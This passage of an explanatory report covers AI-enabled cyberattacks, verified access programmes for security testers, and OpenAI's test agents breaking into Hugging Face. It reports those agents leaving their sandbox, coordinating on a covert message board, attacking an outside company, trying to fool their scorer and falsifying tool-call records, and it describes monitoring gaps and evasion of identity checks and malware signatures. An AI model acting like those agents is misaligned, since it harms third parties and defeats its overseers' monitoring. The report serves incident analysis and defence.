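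Campaigns that span several customers are even harder to detect. If an attacker uses keys stolen from five companies, each company's records contain only part of the campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite activity across several accounts in their announcements as a reason for wider monitoring, but neither explains how its software would compare records held in separate customers' storage. A developer that saw only the alerts might notice five similar ones in a week, but it could not check whether they all involved the same target unless the alerts included a protected form of the target's identity, such as a hash.

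The developer also loses a way to improve its detectors. Anthropic does not use EFS data to train models or classifiers, and its staff cannot examine a sample of flagged conversations to count the false alarms. It therefore depends on customers to report what their reviews find. Customers will be able to report false alarms, but they will have nothing to review when an attack raises no alarm.

These losses look large compared with 30-day retention and human review. But EFS and Private Safety Processing both give the developer a chance to see a wider pattern, whereas ordinary zero retention lets it judge only each request as it arrives. They also affect only approved organisations, so the developer still holds the records of most other accounts. Anthropic has kept stricter rules for some users whose work most resembles an attack. It says everyone in its programme for vetted security professionals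 has to accept data retention unless their organisation has an exemption for Fable or Mythos.

Metz reports that OpenAI is running an early trial of "private inference", which would hide prompts and outputs from OpenAI even while its model processes them. Any classifier that reads conversations would then have to run inside the same protected system, and OpenAI would see only the information about an attack that the system released.

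## How can an attack be told from authorised security testing?

Suppose the furniture retailer hires a security firm to find out whether an intruder could reach its customer database. The firm's tester points an agent at the web shop, and the agent reaches the database server by the same route as the attacker in the earlier example. If a thief ran the same agent against the same shop, the developer would receive the same requests in the same order. The retailer agreed only to the tester's break-in, but that agreement is in its contract with the security firm and doesn't appear in the commands.

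Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity inherently dual use. A test and a theft usually differ only at the end. A tester copies a few rows of the customer table as proof and writes a report, while a thief takes the whole table and may demand money for it. Anthropic's rules rely on this difference. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July 2026, prohibits mass data theft and ransomware because they are almost always malicious, but lets vetted users apply to exploit flaws and build attack tools. A detector that flagged only clearly criminal acts would rarely flag an honest tester, but the thief would already be in the database when it raised an alarm.

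Criminals have long used the same scanners and password crackers as security testers, and they now use the same kind of agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that several operations ran on freely available frameworks for offensive agents, such as PentAGI, or on versions derived from them. One of the criminals, GTG-50020, kept a scope file for each target, which in an authorised test lists the systems the client allows the tester to attack. GTG-50020's file launched a group of agents that searched for flaws, exploited them, checked whether the access worked and added the results to a report. A detector that treated a scope file or a tidy report as a sign of authorised testing would have misclassified this operation.

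### Why a claim of permission proves little

A user can tell the model that they have permission to test the system, but attackers do this too. GTG-1002's operators, for example, posed as security staff. The claim is useful evidence only if honest testers make it much more often than attackers do. Attackers may make it more often, because they know it can get them past a refusal, while many testers see no need to explain themselves to a tool.

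Suppose 2,000 testers and 20 attackers use a model, and half of the testers and 80 per cent of the attackers say they have permission. That is 1,000 testers and 16 attackers, so a person who says this has a 1.6 per cent chance of being an attacker, compared with 1 per cent for the whole group.

Adding detail to a claim of authorisation hardly helps, because an attacker can invent a client and a contract number, or have a language model draft a letter of authorisation. Such details are as easy for attackers to write as for testers, and evidence distinguishes the two only if it is harder for attackers to produce.

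Agents make the problem worse. An attacker can write the false claim once, in the harness's standing instructions, and every sub-agent receives it. A human contractor who doubted a job could phone the retailer, but a model normally has only its context to go on, and the attacker controls much of that.

### What verification adds

Suppose the 2,000 testers and 20 attackers behave exactly alike. However long the developer watches any one of them, the chance that this user is an attacker stays at about 1 per cent. Now suppose the developer adds a check outside the conversation, such as examining identity documents and business records, and that 95 per cent of testers pass it but only 5 per cent of attackers do.

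| Group | Testers | Attackers | Chance that a member is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 20 | about 1% |
| Verified | 1,900 | 1 | about 0.05% |
| Unverified | 100 | 19 | about 16% |

The developer can now treat the same behaviour differently in the two groups. Under the decision rule for classifiers, blocking everyone would be worthwhile only if missing an attacker did at least 100 times as much harm as blocking a tester. That threshold falls to about five times for the unverified group and rises to 1,900 times for the verified group.

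These results depend on nearly all honest testers getting verified. If only 40 per cent did, because the rest found the process too slow or did not qualify, 1,200 testers would remain in the unverified group with the 19 attackers. The chance that an unverified user was an attacker would then fall from 16 to 1.6 per cent, only slightly higher than without verification.

The results also depend on attackers failing the check. If half of them got through, perhaps with stolen accounts, the verified group would contain ten attackers instead of one. They would still make up only 0.5 per cent of the group, but they would face much weaker safeguards than before.

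### Evidence that could establish permission

An identity check usually involves a passport or similar document and a live photograph. The check makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, but it does not show which systems that person is authorised to attack. Criminals have also found ways round such checks. GTG-50020 used automated sign-ups to get past identity verification on exchanges and marketplaces, and saved the verified accounts for later. It also sent victims to fake verification pages that relayed everything to the real service, so it could capture the verified session after the victim completed a genuine identity check. Anthropic did not report any use of these methods against its own programme for security professionals, but the same trick could work there.

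A developer can confirm a user's employer from business registers and company email addresses. A confirmed employer makes it more likely that the work is honest, but an employee can misuse an account or keep using it after leaving. Skill and industry experience don't guarantee honest work either. Anthropic identified two operators of GTG-10007, an espionage operation that targeted about 50 organisations, as computing students at a Chinese university. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for an offensive security job at another.

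The developer could ask the user to prove control of the target by publishing a random code in the records of the retailer's internet domain, which normally only the retailer's administrators can change. A hired tester would have to ask the retailer to do this, which would also confirm that the retailer had given permission. However, an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account can pass this check too. The Russian espionage group described earlier used stolen administrator credentials to change the domain records of companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. The check is therefore most useful before a test starts, when an outside attacker is less likely to have such access.

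A written scope, which names the systems, dates and methods that the owner has approved, comes closest to a record of permission. An attacker can forge one, so the AI developer would have to confirm it with the owner, using contact details that did not come from the user. Even when the scope is genuine, an agent can go beyond it. An agent testing a retailer's systems might find a password for a delivery company's server and try it within seconds, although the retailer cannot give permission to attack its suppliers. A human tester usually has time to check the contract first, but an agent acts so quickly that software has to compare each target with the approved list before the command runs.

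Testers need nobody else's permission to work in an isolated range, a set of machines that they own and have cut off from other networks. But the developer sees only the results that the harness returns, and an attacker can label a real company's server as a practice machine. Attackers also use real ranges to prepare. GTG-10007 tested its exploits on laboratory copies of network security products and separately tried to exploit the same products at government organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, built a test setup for a flaw in WordPress, the website software, and then exploited the flaw on at least four victims' sites.

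### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has tried to turn some of this evidence into a formal process. Until October 2026, it ran two programmes. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for vetted professionals. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic merged them into one programme with three tiers. Each tier includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the tiers differ in how much work the safeguards allow.

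| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight systems, bank transfer systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
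| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Defense Access is the easiest tier to enter. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. An organisation must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer allows long-lived keys.

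Red Team Access requires evidence of professional offensive work. An established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two certified testers. It must also provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. An in-house team must show that its organisation has a security programme, name its leader and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

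Organisations in this tier must also use company accounts and devices, carry out background checks and control their outbound network connections. Outbound controls matter particularly for agents, because a firewall that lets the agent reach only the client's addresses can stop it from attacking the delivery company, even if the model gets the scope wrong. The firewall offers no protection if a thief runs the agent on another computer.

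Apart from the in-house team's confirmation, most of these proofs are about the tester, not the particular test. A genuine accreditation shows that a firm does penetration testing, but not that the retailer hired it this week. Anthropic still depends largely on the customer's word for that, though the word of a named firm with a reputation and an account to lose is much better evidence than a claim in an anonymous prompt.

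By default, members may use the programme only for their own organisation's systems and for independent bug hunting within the relevant rules. A firm that tests other companies needs further approval and normally has to register a managed service, in which its own staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work. Anthropic could check in some cases whether members keep to these limits. If an account approved only for internal work starts scanning somebody else's network, its verified status should not make that activity less suspicious.

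At every tier, Anthropic also bans physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) notes that Red Team Access still blocks ransomware and tests of high-risk safety systems in real time. Anthropic normally requires members to accept data retention, which it uses to monitor them for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access.

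Anthropic tested the tiers' safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a set of multistage cyber operations. For each tier it tested, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten challenges five times. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that this was effectively the same as the model's 67.6 per cent success rate with no safeguards.

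The safeguards can therefore separate defensive work from offensive work fairly well, at least on this small set. The test does not measure whether they can separate permitted offensive work from crime. A criminal with a Red Team account would presumably get the same full performance as an honest tester, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on keeping criminals out of that tier and detecting any who get in.

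### OpenAI's version

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. OpenAI says that in April it added tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders, and gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with additional cyber abilities. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, in August, when many defenders were complaining that models refused their legitimate work.

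| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Offensive testing | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |
| Further approval | Specialized Access, with a US government review | GPT-6 Cyber, for selected Red organisations |
| Individuals | Defense only | Blue only, with a few exceptions |
| Effect of a higher tier | Weaker cyber safeguards on the same models | Fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised models |
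| Zero data retention | Only with an exemption | Not included; needs a separate arrangement |

OpenAI's rules vary more from model to model. Under Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol refuses less security work than usual, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards and becomes more permissive only under Red. A defender may therefore need a higher level of trust to do the same job with a newer model. This makes sense if the newer model would help an attacker more, but it leaves many vetted defenders unable to use the best model for some of their work.

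Individuals who apply for Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device for signing in. Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. An administrator enables it for particular people or projects, and users of Codex then switch it on before making a request. This keeps the looser safeguards away from most of a company's traffic, although someone who hijacked an approved user's session could switch it on too.

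OpenAI defines cyber abuse to include dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised, so the definition also covers a tester who exceeds the agreed scope. OpenAI also recommends isolated environments, defined authorisation scopes and human oversight of riskier work, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*. Like Anthropic, though, it makes users responsible for staying within the scope.

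### The stolen key and the bug bounties

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals that it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The criminals stole API keys for AI services during their break-ins. One attacker then used a stolen key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain, probed a company that provides digital identities, continued an attack on a nonprofit and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

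In a case like this, the account belongs to a genuine customer, who would pass verification even though a thief is using the key. Anthropic did not report that the key had any special access or explain how it detected the misuse. A change in the account's behaviour might have exposed the attacker, since a company that had used Claude to write software would suddenly have appeared to be attacking a retailer. But if the key's owner had been a penetration-testing firm, new targets and stolen passwords would have been part of its ordinary work. A thief may therefore be hardest to notice on a verified testing firm's account.

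GTG-50029 deliberately made such changes harder to spot. Its software rotated between stolen keys and mixed its requests with those of the legitimate owners. A developer that looked only at an account's total activity might have seen a modest increase.

Replacing keys every week would have made GTG-50014's three weeks of activity harder, because the attacker would have needed at least three keys. But a thief who still has access to the victim's computers can steal each new key. In another case that Anthropic describes, criminals offered malicious software disguised as AI tools, including Claude Code. The software kept sending the criminals new credentials after the victims replaced the old ones.

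OpenAI has a stronger control for GPT-6 Cyber, which accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has put on an approved list. A thief who copies an API key would have to send requests through the customer's own network. That is still possible, but it also gives the customer a chance to detect the theft.

An actor in GTG-50014 raised a different problem by claiming to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, a platform on which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. The actor said the money came from two companies that the actor had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic reported the claim but did not say that it had confirmed the payments.

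If the claim is true, the same person was a welcome researcher and a criminal to the same companies at different times. A bounty programme permits outsiders to search certain systems for flaws under published rules, but not to steal data or demand a ransom. A developer could have correctly confirmed the actor's identity, HackerOne record and permission to test, and still have helped with the extortion. Anthropic accepts bug bounty hunters for Defense Access and treats public bounty profiles as evidence that it can check. Such a profile is useful because it shows that somebody has reported flaws in the past, but it doesn't establish what they will do with the next one they find.

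### Is gated access worth the cost?

The main argument for gated access is that it lets a developer be stricter with everyone else. Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, which would be hard to justify if professionals had no alternative. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a capable model's cyber abilities. While that remains true, asking who the user is at least adds evidence that a classifier cannot get from the conversation.

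Anthropic says that vetted defenders, the Glasswing partners, also found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure is rough because it comes from a survey of some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. It also counts flaws found rather than attacks prevented. Even so, it suggests that refusing all advanced security work would leave many vulnerabilities unfound.

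The access rules are hardest on small organisations and people working alone. A freelance penetration tester cannot get Red Team Access or apply for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. A new firm may have to wait a year to qualify, and a two-person firm has to arrange background checks and network controls that a bank already has. Anthropic also said on its July help page that it expected to occasionally decline eligible applicants by mistake. Under the current rules, declined applicants can reapply after seven days.

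OpenAI has tried to help defenders who have little money. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes a programme that gives priority to water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source software. The programme may pay for the tools and training that a small water company needs, but it does not help a freelancer whom the rules exclude from the higher tier.

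Gated access also lets AI companies influence which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that a security firm's competitive position now depends partly on its access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in who gets access, since both sell security products. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. It also reported that OpenAI had given a small group of testers, including the US government, access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and declined to name the organisations. Secrecy may protect those testers from thieves, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether OpenAI chose them fairly.

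The US government has also had a large influence on who can use frontier models. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that two weeks later the government allowed a small group of defenders to use Mythos 5 again. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected to making this the normal procedure. By July, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the government was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

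Defenders abroad lost time as a result. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a letter in which the head of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it in September. The October programme is more open, since Anthropic describes a US government review only for the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations to that tier, both in the US and abroad.

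For any tier, Anthropic may consider an applicant's legal environment and the risk that it could be forced to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns about where a powerful tool might end up, but they mean that an honest tester can fail verification for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Under the earlier calculation, each such failure makes a lack of verification weaker evidence of an attack.

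Gated access makes verified accounts more valuable to criminals. Anthropic found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days while seeking access to an unreleased Claude model. It did not get access, but the attempt shows that trusted-access programmes need to prepare for determined thieves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned stronger barriers against unauthorised users joining Daybreak.

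A developer therefore has to keep monitoring people after verifying them, but with a different kind of detector. One that flags exploits would go off constantly in a Red Team account. Signs that somebody else has taken over the account, or that the targets fall outside the approved work, are more useful. A new device, an unfamiliar harness or a target unconnected with the firm's known clients might each have an innocent explanation, but all three together would justify calling the firm.

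Developers can avoid part of the problem by giving users the results of security work without direct control of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how a product can run Mythos in the background and return only a patch or a security alert, so the user cannot ask for an exploit. Claude Security works this way when it scans a customer's code. Someone who scanned stolen code could still learn where its flaws are, but would have to write the exploit by other means. The approach suits routine scanning and repair much better than penetration testing, in which the client pays the tester to show that a break-in works.

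## Why were intrusions by developers' own agents noticed late?

Identity checks and account monitoring are designed to catch attackers who are customers. In July 2026, agents in internal testing at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the agents were its own.

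There were other cases that year. An agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal in June came to light in August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and it reported a fourth breach in September. Meta and Google also had cases involving the testing firm Irregular. The Hugging Face intrusion is especially useful for studying detection because the victim, the developer and outside reviewers have all published accounts of it.

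### An attack without a customer

A developer's misuse safeguards are meant to catch customers who ask for forbidden help, give a false identity or use a stolen key. OpenAI's agents were not working for a customer, so there was no false identity to expose and no account to ban. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives software with a specified flaw and has to write a working exploit. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that screen customers' requests so that it could measure the models' full ability.

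Those classifiers would have been poor at distinguishing intrusions from permitted testing anyway, because every agent in a hacking test is trying to write exploits. An agent that attacks something outside the test differs only in its target, and a developer can seldom check whether a customer's target is permitted.

In its own test, however, OpenAI knew exactly which targets it had approved. It also had the agents' commands and their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and it had no customer's privacy to protect. OpenAI therefore had better evidence than it would have about almost any outside attacker.

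### How the warnings accumulated

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Together with Hugging Face's account, it gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for each other on an internal server | No reported alarm |
| 26 May | Used that server to reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access at around this time |
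| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | A second alarm; responders found the compromise and took the server offline |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again after OpenAI restarted its tests | No reported alarm |
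| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alarm |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents nine days after it began, 23 days after the June alarm and nearly eight weeks after one of its teams had seen agents on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. A better detector would help only with the warnings that nobody saw.

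OpenAI failed to act on the June alarm. Its responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and discovered that the agents were using the server as a message board. They had identified the agents behind the break-in two weeks before it happened, but let the test continue. When a test is designed to make agents hack, staff may easily mistake a real intrusion for part of the exercise.

In July, OpenAI treated the compromise mainly as a software problem. It rebuilt the server, closed the flaws it had found and reported one to the software's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered. The company then resumed testing with agents whose training had overlapped with the earlier message board, and those agents soon set up another.

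Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner. The agents first extracted secrets from its systems early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company used language models to sort its security alarms, and that it found the break-in by correlating several signals.

Even so, the agents had enough time to go from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, which took them under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's later report, says that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the signals' priority or connected them in time. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alarms to page a responder within minutes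 on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face recognised an autonomous agent system from its many thousands of actions across short-lived computing environments, but did not know which model it used. Its investigators first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack commands in their requests. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

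On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led its staff to files that contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, a detail that Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

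OpenAI's discovery was partly luck, since the activity that set off the 19 July alarm was not part of the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of their role only from Hugging Face. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might eventually have made the connection itself.

### How the agents worked together

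OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had received tasks they could not solve as intended, and they started looking for a way to trick the program that scored the test.

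One agent opened the board with a request for help. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a larger computing budget took over its notes and began assigning work to others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents also adopted commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, although coordination sometimes failed.

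Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others useful information. METR concludes that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. It also cautions that some of the coordination may have distracted agents from their goals.

After an agent posted a working way to extract files from Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose very quickly from about 20 to over 90 per cent. A monitor that read one transcript at a time would have seen an agent stray from its task. Comparing transcripts could have shown that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had turned their attention to the same outside company within hours, which is much stronger evidence that something was wrong.

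The server's contents should also have stood out. The part of its storage that held the message board contained about 20 million entries. Most were not messages, and METR's initial inspection suggested that fewer than 5 per cent of these non-message entries came from ordinary use. Anomaly detection is often difficult because normal activity is hard to define, but it would have been easier on a server that existed to supply software packages.

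METR found that agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and discussed how to fool the scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, where the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and the stated purpose of the tampering was always to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. Still, a monitor that relies on the action log could miss a more careful attempt.

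The reasoning also led METR to disagree with Hugging Face about the agents' motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Hugging Face infers from about 17,600 recovered actions that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. Hugging Face's records were good enough to reconstruct the break-in in detail, but they were weaker evidence of its purpose.

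Much of the attack had subsided before Hugging Face cut off access. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. The drop in activity is therefore weak evidence of how well anybody's defences worked.

### How far the outside review goes

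Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the period the reviewers could examine. METR gives the official window as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned remedies. The account of the missed warnings in May, June and early July therefore still comes mainly from OpenAI.

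The records within that window were fairly complete. METR traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that its transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. A simple text search for the board had found 1,196 of these transcripts, so the figure of about 1,200 agents does not depend much on interpretation.

The descriptions of what the agents were trying to do are less certain. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Sol made errors that the researchers were sometimes slow to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Copies of Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out.

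The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to look for root causes in the model's training and check whether the developer's fixes would address them. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. A shorter review like this one can establish basic facts sooner, but it leaves the developer to judge its own fixes.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first shut down the models. By 23 July, it had stopped all reported workloads that used the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped training and using the research model and others derived from it. It kept ExploitGym disabled.

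For the longer term, OpenAI is relying heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring. Before the incident, it monitored reasoning mainly when staff used its models for programming. It has now extended this to training and evaluation runs, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors examine an agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the sequence of its actions.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding concerning activity. The most serious alarms page someone at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

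The pause rule addresses the failure in June better than another detector would. But the staff who let the test continue knew that agents were scanning the network and judged that this did not require a stop. OpenAI therefore also needs clear rules about which true alarms are serious. It is writing a list of triggers that includes attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs.

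Pausing an internal test also does less harm than blocking an honest customer, so a developer can tolerate more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of 20,000 harmless runs, staff could review the 20 false alarms in ten hours, at half an hour each. The same error rate across millions of customer sessions would produce thousands of false alarms, which would be much harder to manage.

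OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents described their plans so openly. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, it gives no false-alarm rate, and METR did not test the claim. A day's warning would have helped only if the responders had stopped the test, and they did not stop it after the two-week warning in June.

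OpenAI also reports that its customer classifiers would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym outputs, which is unsurprising because the benchmark asks for exploits. A more relevant test used auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. OpenAI also tested prevention, and found that its customer harness and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

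### Searching for uncontrolled AI in public data

Outsiders cannot read a developer's internal transcripts. In June 2026, less than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, Bollinger and colleagues proposed using open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, to look for AI systems outside human control. They list traces such as leaked keys, procurement records and reports to AI incident databases, as well as the behavioural signs their interviewees discussed.

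The researchers would first look for signs of deception or disobedience in conversations that users publish online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already runs an observatory that has documented hundreds of incidents this way. The researchers would also compare an AI system's reports to its operators with its actions, and search internet address records, security certificates and hosting data for AI systems that copy themselves or make unexpected connections.

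They are most confident about traffic to the companies that run large models for others. An agent needs a model for every step, and only a few companies can supply the most capable models. A computer that repeatedly contacts one of these companies for no known reason could therefore be hosting an agent. But many legitimate businesses contact them all day, and most of the traffic data is private. An agent that runs on a local model would not appear in the data.

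The Hugging Face case would have been hard to find this way. The models ran on OpenAI's own systems, so they did not have to contact an outside provider for each step. The agents left commands and stolen data in public Hugging Face datasets and on public file-sharing services, but encoded them. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. Someone searching public data might have noticed strange files but not known what they were for.

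Telling an uncontrolled agent from one sent by a criminal would have been even harder. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and correctly concluded that agents had run the whole attack. It then suggested that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were reasonable, but the agents belonged to a developer that did not know about the attack.

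The choice of target was a clue that no person had ordered the intrusion. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, which was little to gain from such an elaborate intrusion. Bollinger and colleagues recommend looking for this kind of mismatch. But a person who wanted to cheat on a benchmark might have sent an agent after the same files. The evidence that nobody had done so was in OpenAI's records, where METR found that the agents' original instructions limited them to the flaw specified in their task.

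Bollinger and colleagues accept that public data alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They therefore propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI developers, that would receive data from cloud and model providers. In July, such a body could have compared Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's. Hugging Face had found an OpenAI server name and OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials, but the companies connected the two only when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked.

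## Do an organisation's ordinary defences still work, and how fast must they act?

Hugging Face found the July intrusion before OpenAI did, by connecting alarms from its own security tools. Such tools rely mainly on signatures and anomaly detection. AI agents make both methods less reliable, but both still work. At least one recent victim lost far more time after detecting an attack than before detecting it.

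### Signatures when agents rebuild the malware

A new malware signature used to cost the attacker more than the defender. Once a security company recognised a piece of malware, it could protect all its customers at once, while the attacker had to pay skilled people to change the malware or write something new.

The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products recognised it, so replacing detected malware took much less effort. At least one operator spoke Russian, and Anthropic considers the activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and makers of military drones, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

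Once no security product recognised the rebuilt malware, the agents placed it on disposable servers, ready for the next attack. The human operators mainly refined the agents' instructions. Some of the malware also blocked security updates on the victim's computer, so a new signature might never reach the infected machines.

Suppose a security company takes ten days to recognise each new version of some malware, and the attacker's programmers then take ten days to replace it. The company's signature blocks the malware half of the time. If agents can replace each recognised version in two hours, the signature blocks the malware less than 1 per cent of the time, although the company does the same work. To get back to half, the company would have to recognise each new version within two hours.

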